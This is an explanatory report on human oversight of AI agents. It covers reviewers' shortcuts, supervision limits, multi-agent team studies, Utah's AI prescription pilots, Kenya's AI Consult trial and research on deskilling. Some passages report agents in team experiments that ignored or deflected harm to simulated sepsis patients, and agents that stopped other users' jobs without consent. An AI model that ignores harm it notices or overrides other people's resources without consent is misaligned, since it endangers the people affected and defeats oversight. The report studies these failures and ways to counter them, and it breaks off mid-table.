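To keep up, the developers used shortcuts. Several judged the agent's work by its plan, but in Microsoft's studies of finished work, many errors came from carrying out a good plan badly.

Many also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, but how much a passed test shows depends on who wrote it. For example, if an agent misreads a shop's 30-day refund limit as 60 days and also writes the tests, it will test for 60 days and the wrong code will pass. One developer argued that if people reviewed the tests and the specification thoroughly enough, nobody would need to read the code. People would then have less to read, but a mistake in the specification would go straight into the product.

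Other developers skimmed the code or the agent's summary, or trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the results agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but two models can easily misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

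Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Interviews can't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, so a company would have to test that on its own code.

The sample was unusual in more than its number of Microsoft employees. Twelve of the 17 used agents every day, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and most worked at firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. The interviews took place about half a year before Claude Code introduced agent teams, in which a lead agent gives work to several others in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*).

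### How many agents one person can keep busy

Suppose an agent works for *a* minutes and then needs *h* minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep at most *n* agents busy, where

n = 1 + a / h

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most five agents. Adding a sixth only lengthens the queue of agents waiting for attention. If switching between tasks takes the person another three minutes each time, the limit drops to three and a half. Agents that can work for longer don't raise the limit if their output takes proportionally longer to review.

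Agents that edit the same project can also make conflicting changes. Among *n* agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 10 pairs for five agents and 190 for twenty. Most pairs will never conflict, but somebody has to know which ones could.

At Anthropic, one person can no longer follow everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck.

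*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long it would take to read agents' output, based on the average amount of text they produce per session, converted to words, and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Reading one week of output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 hours in legal and policy work, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

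The 424 hours are an upper limit, since much of what a coding agent writes is of no interest once the code works. But a developer who read agent output for 20 hours a week would see less than 5 percent of it, so it matters a great deal which parts they read.

The agents give little help in choosing which request to handle first. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Some employees have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. This saves attention, but the sorting agent, like any reviewer, will sometimes rank an emergency too low.

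Press accounts disagree about what another of the study's figures measures. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in sessions come from agents waiting for a person, while *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the agent is idle for 80 percent of an interactive session. If delays made up a tenth of a session, the first claim would mean that agents spend only 8 percent of the session waiting for people.

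Even if Dominguez is right, idle agents need not be a loss. A developer who starts 20 of the agents in the example needs 100 minutes to attend to every agent once. In that time, each agent works for 20 minutes and spends the other 80 waiting for the developer or interacting with them. The agents are idle 80 percent of the time, but the developer is always busy and gets no more done than with five agents.

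### The growth of "meta-work"

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for tasks such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their work. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that meta-work's share of Anthropic's agent sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent in six months. The category covers managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, 29 percent, according to Hochstein, who describes the figure as an estimate of time spent.

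The figures show that Anthropic's staff increasingly use agents to run other agents, but they are weaker evidence of how tired the staff are, because they measure shares of sessions rather than working time. They leave out an hour a developer spends reading an agent's code without opening a session, but include a session in which one agent reviews another's code while the developer is at lunch. Some of the rise may therefore come from oversight work that employees have handed to agents, which could even have reduced their own load.

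The study drew on usage logs, personnel records, calendars, Slack messages and 17 interviews, all from one company that sells the agents. Neely calls this a thin basis for a general rule, and points out that measuring idle time by the clock can count the hours after a person goes home for the night as a bottleneck.

People also seem to be coordinating more with each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hochstein mentions the researchers' guess that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation.

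### What happens when agents coordinate themselves

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a division of work in which people set the strategy and Claude carries it out. If a lead agent divides the job among other agents, the person no longer has to coordinate each step, but someone still has to make sure the combined result is acceptable.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams of nine on the same programming jobs. In each team, a project manager agent split the job into eight modules and assigned each to a coder. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

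One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 artificial patient records. The researchers then tested the software on 100 other records, 28 of which were for patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

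No software could do both. To catch 95 percent, it has to treat at least 27 patients, and even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

It can treat only 14 people on a budget of $1,000 per patient, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap was 59 percentage points, or 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. It was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 points with two other models.

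The second job was a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different job.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists call the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. To look for similar behaviour in their agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tried the complete software on real data, seen it fail patients and tried to fix it.

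Agents in teams tested the complete software less often. On average, an agent noticed harm to patients in only about 27 percent of the ordinary teams' runs on the sepsis job. Agents that noticed the harm were more likely than an agent working alone to ignore it, explain it away or call it another agent's responsibility.

In other settings, users want agents to keep to their assigned work. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks agents that go beyond their assignment, and it checks tasks when one agent hands them to another. But an agent that stays within its module will not repair a fault in how the modules fit together, and the reviewer has no unauthorised action to block.

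Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. This table shows how many more percentage points of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Average over five models | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 59 | 36 | 35 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 54 | 16 | −3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 54 | 16 | 7 |
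| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 79 | 23 | 38 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 84 | 29 | 36 |

The group chat let all nine agents raise problems and settle questions. It helped Mythos Preview a lot but didn't help Opus 4.6 at all, so a company could not rely on it.

The researchers tried several kinds of peer review, using separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other and the project manager, but none reliably closed the gap. One likely reason is that a reviewer who approves modules one at a time can approve all eight without seeing the whole system. That can't be the full explanation, because review also failed when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system.

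Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. The manager could read the project's files but had no tools for editing them.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The project manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished software and let it change any file, whoever had written it. It therefore had both the duty to check the software as a whole and the power to fix it, a combination that Gaube and colleagues want for human overseers.

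Every coder received the safety document, which stated what the complete system had to achieve, along with an assignment. By itself, the document helped modestly and unevenly. It didn't make the agents test more often or notice more harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own modules. The lead and the document therefore appear to work in different ways, which would explain why using both was most reliable.

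### How much of the gap the missing checks explain

To estimate the effect of the missing checks, the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether an agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In these comparisons, single agents led teams by an average of 4 points instead of 24, so the three behaviours account for about 84 percent of the gap. They also account for 76 percent of the benefit from the safety lead, but only 6 percent of the benefit from the document.

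These percentages are less certain than the figures in the table. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but could only observe how much the agents tested. The model that labelled the runs also had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced what it searched for.

The explanation also fits the news recommender much less well. There, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and a safety lead alone improved the result by less than two points on average. The lead and document together improved it by between 8 and 9 points, compared with 12 for a single agent.

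In a third test, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. The other Claude models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents to begin with. All the agents were Claude models, so companies that use other models would need to run their own tests. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work.

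The sepsis results also call for caution because catching more cases is not necessarily an improvement. With Mythos Preview, a team with both the lead and the document caught 25 percentage points more cases than a single agent, but software can catch every case by treating everybody, at $4,000 a patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard of good behaviour, though a hospital might want a different balance between missed cases and unnecessary treatment.

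That balance was for a person to settle, not the agents. A person who did the sum above before the run would have seen that the two goals conflict, and could have raised the budget or accepted a lower target. Dhanorkar's developers did this kind of joint planning with one agent, and it is still needed when a lead agent divides up the work.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in all of these teams shared a task, but two developers' agents may compete for the same test machines or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison covered 77 simulated scenarios in four settings, and the teams did worse in every setting.

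One setting was a merge queue, the line in which code changes wait to enter a shared project. Four users each wanted a fix merged before a release, but the one or two test machines could not test them all in time. Teams whose agents could exchange comments achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5. A single coordinating agent achieved 92 and 93 percent with the same models, respectively.

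The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first. The teams ordered 19 to 49 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the model and scenario. The researchers then told the agents the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent that dropped the last change in line. After that, the teams ordered 97 percent of pairs correctly, although each scenario had only five such runs. With Opus 5, the teams did about as well with the priorities alone, so they had lacked a decision that a release manager can make once and state in a sentence.

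In larger groups, where 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice.

GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score, so a company that watched only the total would be pleased with the result even though agents had interfered with some of its researchers' jobs.

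Agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 agents that could message each other succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 81.0 percent for those that couldn't. Both groups could read shared patient notes. Missing information usually didn't cause the failures. When the Opus 5 messaging teams failed to book a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases.

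Clearer instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told each agent to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. However, the researchers wrote these rules after seeing how the agents failed, and a clinic would have to discover its own failures first.

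Another weakness of agents that run on the same model is that they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs because too many agents requested the same option. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. Giving agents different numbers requires no human attention, but it failed with another model, Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

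A single coordinator avoids many of these conflicts, but it has to see every user's request. That is usually acceptable within one software team. Customers of rival firms might object, and they share no release manager to set priorities. In such cases, the platform that runs the shared resource has to set the rules. Paliskara and colleagues found that one effective rule in some settings was a check that made each agent read the others' messages before committing to an order or a booking.

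## Two clinical deployments: staged review and rationed alerts

The agents that booked urgent appointments worked in a simulated clinic, where their mistakes harmed nobody. In a real clinic, an unchecked mistake can reach a patient, and the clinicians who could catch it have little time. Two deployments deal with this in opposite ways. In Utah, physicians check an AI system's prescriptions, reviewing fewer as its record grows. In Kenya, a language model checks clinicians' work and interrupts them only when it rates a problem as serious.

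### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah launched a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The state's Office of AI Policy can relax a professional rule for one company for a limited time if the agency regulating the profession agrees. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

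The system can choose only from a short list of low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It cannot order pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules called hard stops block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm a wrong decision can do, but they depend on the information the system has, so a patient who leaves out a pregnancy could get past them.

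Physicians review the system's decisions in three stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and the state describe the stages differently:

| Stage | Bruce | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly, afterwards |
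| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10 percent each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The state also sets conditions for leaving the first stage. The physicians must agree with the system at least 95 percent of the time, and the system must not have missed any hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients would not be enough for that. The state's page may describe its approach in general terms, but Nolla is bound by the safety protocol attached to its agreement.

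Both versions relax the approval requirement as the system proves reliable, as Singapore's framework suggests, but Utah can also tighten it. Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Finding enough physicians at short notice could be hard. If a review takes three minutes and the system issues 2,000 prescriptions a month, one physician can audit 10 percent of them in ten hours. Having two physicians approve every prescription would take 200 hours, so Nolla would need to keep reviewers in reserve or stop prescribing.

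### The earlier pilot of prescription renewals

Utah had tried staged review on a narrower task a year earlier. Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on an approved list. The system cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

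In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, a physician checks a random sample. The sample is about 10 percent, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend this pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives as the main reason that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of the pilot's first phase, but it won't apply in the second.

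The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that renewals are not routine paperwork, because a patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or a new medicine may interact with the old one. The state replied to the board that the system asks about side effects, interactions and allergies, and must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The disagreement is therefore about whether the system can detect when a renewal is not routine.

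Early results are encouraging but limited. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, but gives no percentages. Comparing the two rates is sensible because physicians often disagree, though automation bias may inflate agreement with the system if reviewers see its recommendation first. The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious, which is safer for patients but sends more cases back to physicians.

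In both pilots a licensed physician is the prescriber of record, even for prescriptions that no physician sees before they go out. Under the renewal agreement, the state will not discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance for AI errors or insure itself. The physician therefore faces less risk, at least to their licence, than the human operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

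### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that reviewers find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

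Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well except when *n* is small.

| Prescriptions without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. A hundred cases without a serious error are enough to rule out a system that makes such errors often, but not to show that the errors are rare enough for a service with tens of thousands of patients. A single serious error in the first 100 cases would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 percent.

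The rule also explains a change Utah made to the renewal pilot. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total. If 240 of those had been for blood pressure and ten for depression, the error rate for antidepressants could still have been as high as 26 percent, even with a clean record. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group of drugs before that group advances, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 1.2 percent for every group. Utah also removed two drugs from the list.

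The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). If reviewers catch half, the limit is 6 percent after 100 clean cases and 1.2 percent after 500. If they caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limit after 100 clean cases would be about 22 percent. Physicians who have only a prescription to review should do much better, and Utah could measure their catch rate by planting errors.

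A second physician helps most if the two miss different errors. Two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors would together catch 91 percent if their misses were unrelated. But both rely on the same information from the patient, so both are likely to miss an error caused by a wrong or missing answer.

Two further assumptions are that later patients resemble the first ones and that the system stays the same. Reviewers also judge a prescription from the information they have at the time, but a bad reaction may not appear until weeks later.

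Sampling in the final stage is a weak way to find rare errors. With a 10 percent sample, the system would have to issue seven bad prescriptions before there was an even chance that the sample included one. Sampling is better at detecting an overall drop in quality. Utah depends on patients and pharmacists to report isolated errors. Patients in the pilot can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

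### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a possible sign of a defect. The clinical officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch something she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

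Penda had earlier used a system of fixed rules, which struggled with the variety of cases its clinicians see. It then built a first version of AI Consult that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits (Korom et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). A tool that works on request can also miss mistakes, because clinicians who don't realise they are making one have no particular reason to ask.

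The second version runs by itself while the clinical officer fills in the patient's record, and shows one of three signals. Green means the model found no issues, yellow means it found minor ones, and red means it found a critical concern. For example, a missing temperature might produce a yellow signal, while a drug the patient is allergic to might produce a red one. The clinical officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

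These levels limit how often clinicians are interrupted, to reduce alert fatigue. But a serious problem that the model wrongly marks green or yellow is easy to overlook. Penda sets the boundaries between levels in the model's instructions, so the clinic, rather than each clinician, chooses between more interruptions and more misses.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in outcomes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half the visits were to clinicians with the tool, according to TIME. Those clinicians made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. These reductions are relative, so for every 100 treatment errors without the tool, there were about 87 with it.

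Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or they may have learned what to write in their notes to avoid alerts. OpenAI partnered with Penda on the study and supplied the model, so independent evidence on patients' health was important.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI decision support tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main measure was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

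| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisations or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower. The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. Neither result shows a clear effect. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

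The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospitalisations.

Experts also rated 2,000 patient records, and those from clinicians with the tool were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This supports the earlier study, but clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better record doesn't always mean the patient received better care.

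Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that they could attribute to the tool. By the rule of three, finding none among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, again assuming that reviewers would have recognised the connection. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts in the trial. The panel rated 91.8 percent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

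The panel considered the clinical officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers refused the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the responses the panel criticised came from officers who had followed some or all of it. Presumably many did an easy part, such as completing the notes, and left out something that the panel thought mattered. If so, clinicians often noticed the alerts but did not fully deal with the problem, and making the alerts more prominent would not help much.

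The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its ratings do not show how many serious problems the tool marked green or yellow. To estimate that miss rate, Penda would need physicians to review a random sample of visits that produced no red alert.

### Opposite directions of checking

A missed error has different consequences in the two deployments. In Utah's later stages, the AI's decision goes ahead unless a person or a fixed rule stops it, so a missed error can reach the patient. In Kenya, a clinician makes every decision, so if the model misses a problem, the patient gets the care the clinician would have given without it. This advantage would shrink if clinicians stopped thinking for themselves when they saw a green signal. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on the tool could erode clinicians' skills, a concern Bainbridge raised about plant operators.

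Utah's design is meant to free physicians from most of the work on simple cases. AI Consult doesn't remove any of the clinician's tasks, and visits were no shorter with it. It gives clinicians a second opinion on every visit without a colleague having to read the notes, and the model costs about four cents per patient.

### Monitoring by capability in hospitals

Someone still has to monitor a clinical AI system for declining performance, and that work grows as a hospital uses one language model for more tasks. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose organising this monitoring by capability, meaning a general ability such as summarising, translating or extracting facts. All tasks that use the same model and capability would share one monitoring process.

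A hypothetical hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up conversations with patients and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for the omissions to stand out. Pooling the reports shows that the omissions happen when the input is very long, and shortening the input beforehand fixes all three tasks.

Some invented numbers show why pooling helps. Suppose three tasks each normally produce four reports of missing information a month, and one month each produces eight. A single task would produce eight or more by chance about one month in 20, so a busy manager might ignore the increase. The total across all three tasks rises from 12 to 24, and a total of 24 or more would occur by chance in less than one month in 600.

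The approach would also save work, because a hospital with 30 tasks that rely on six capabilities would need six monitoring processes instead of 30, and staff would investigate a shared fault once. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that automated measures and a second language model screen the output, so that people read only the flagged cases. The second model needs checking too. They also want hospitals to name someone who is accountable for finding the cause of a decline, and to have staff regularly practise important tasks without AI so that they can take over if the hospital switches it off.

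Kellogg and colleagues propose this but do not test it in a hospital. Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one task. If reports doubled for the discharge instructions alone, the total would rise from 12 to 16, and a total that high would occur by chance in about one month in six. Utah, by contrast, began to count renewals separately for each group of drugs. Pooled figures are better for finding a fault that several tasks share, but a hospital needs separate figures to show that a particular task is safe. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight.

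## A proposal to design agents around the people who oversee them

Kellogg and colleagues want hospital staff to keep practising the tasks that AI takes over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply a similar concern to everyone who supervises an agent. They argue that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test its proposals.

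### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users carry most of the oversight work. Agents ask them for approval, and companies tell them to double-check the output.
2. Current agents do not give users the means to do this work.
3. Prolonged use of AI weakens the attention and skill that the work requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer".
4. Developers and deployers must therefore support the overseer, through the design of the agent and the organisation of the work.

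The claim about who does the oversight work fits lawyers who use chatbots and developers who answer permission prompts. It fits less well in Utah's acne pilot, where Nolla is responsible for monitoring its own system, and in Claude Code's auto mode, which has taken most permission decisions away from users.

The claim that users lack the means to oversee agents has better support. Users have to judge each step, follow the agent's plan and foresee the consequences while pursuing their own goal. The plans, tool calls and messages they need to do this arrive faster than they can read them. A better display may not be enough, since people in Microsoft's third study missed as many wrong answers with the new design as with the old one.

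Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show it happening.

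### Does using AI weaken skill?

The premise about skill is the most contested. A person can lose a skill or fail to acquire it. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that most controlled studies cover people who are still learning.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. The juniors had apparently built little skill of their own while using AI, which is different from losing skill they already had.

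*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants did fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others did them alone. Everyone then tried three problems without help. The AI group got 57 percent right and the others got 74 percent. But the researchers excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems. AI could hide a lack of ability on those problems, so more weak participants may have remained in the AI group.

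A second trial, with 585 people in the analysis, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with scores of 71 and 77 percent. People who mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent right, while those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes and wrong answers carried no penalty, so some of the drop may be due to a loss of motivation.

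A trial by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic is closer to oversight work. They gave 52 software engineers a coding task with an unfamiliar library and let half of them use AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on diagnosing errors in code, which reviewers have to do.

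Other results suggest the opposite. Fan cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later.

The best-known evidence on established experts concerns software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy, not language models. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

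*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism: the patients differed between the two periods, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The decline still remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after. Their rate did not clearly change, but the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 percent. The two studies together leave the question open.

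Lee and others (not the team behind VArify) surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes that such reports describe experiences and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. For example, someone who thinks less about a routine email may still be able to write one.

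Trattner also describes a study that comes closer to testing verification. Rani and colleagues followed people who checked claims in conversation with an AI over four weeks. Participants' accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over that period. No group worked without AI for the whole period, so the decline may have had another cause.

None of these studies followed people over months of supervising agents. They support the weaker premise that people who let AI supply the answers practise less and often learn less. This matters most for junior staff, who may later have to oversee work they never learned to do. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a single session, so there is reason to protect overseers' attention even if supervising agents causes no lasting loss of skill.

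### How the proposed measures would work

Deliberate friction makes people think before an important decision. A recruiter might have to write down an opinion of an applicant before seeing the AI's score, so that the score does not anchor the opinion. Before a risky approval, the system might show the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Riva and colleagues report that friction of this kind reduced overreliance in experiments, although users liked it less. Friction has to be rare to work. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer, including it in five of 100 daily approvals takes two and a half minutes. Including it in all 100 would take 50 minutes and make it another prompt to click through.

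Mitchell and colleagues also want interfaces that help people catch up after an absence. They suggest, for example, that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. A developer who returns after three hours might also need a list of the agent's assumptions and pending decisions. The list should draw on the log of actions, because an agent's own summary can leave out its failures.

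Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. It limits fatigue and can keep skills in use, but each newcomer needs a handover.

Protected practice sets aside time for people to work without the agent's help. A refund clerk could decide ten claims a week without seeing the agent's recommendation, and the shop could compare these independent decisions with the agent's. Feedback may also help, since *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that telling people about their own use of a language model made them hand over less of their thinking to it.

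Finally, deployers should remove output targets that discourage careful review. A clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour will look less productive if they read carefully. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve, but people who build apps alone on Replit cannot meet this condition.

Several of these measures add work:

| Measure | Effect on workload |
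|---|---|
| Friction | More time for each decision it covers |
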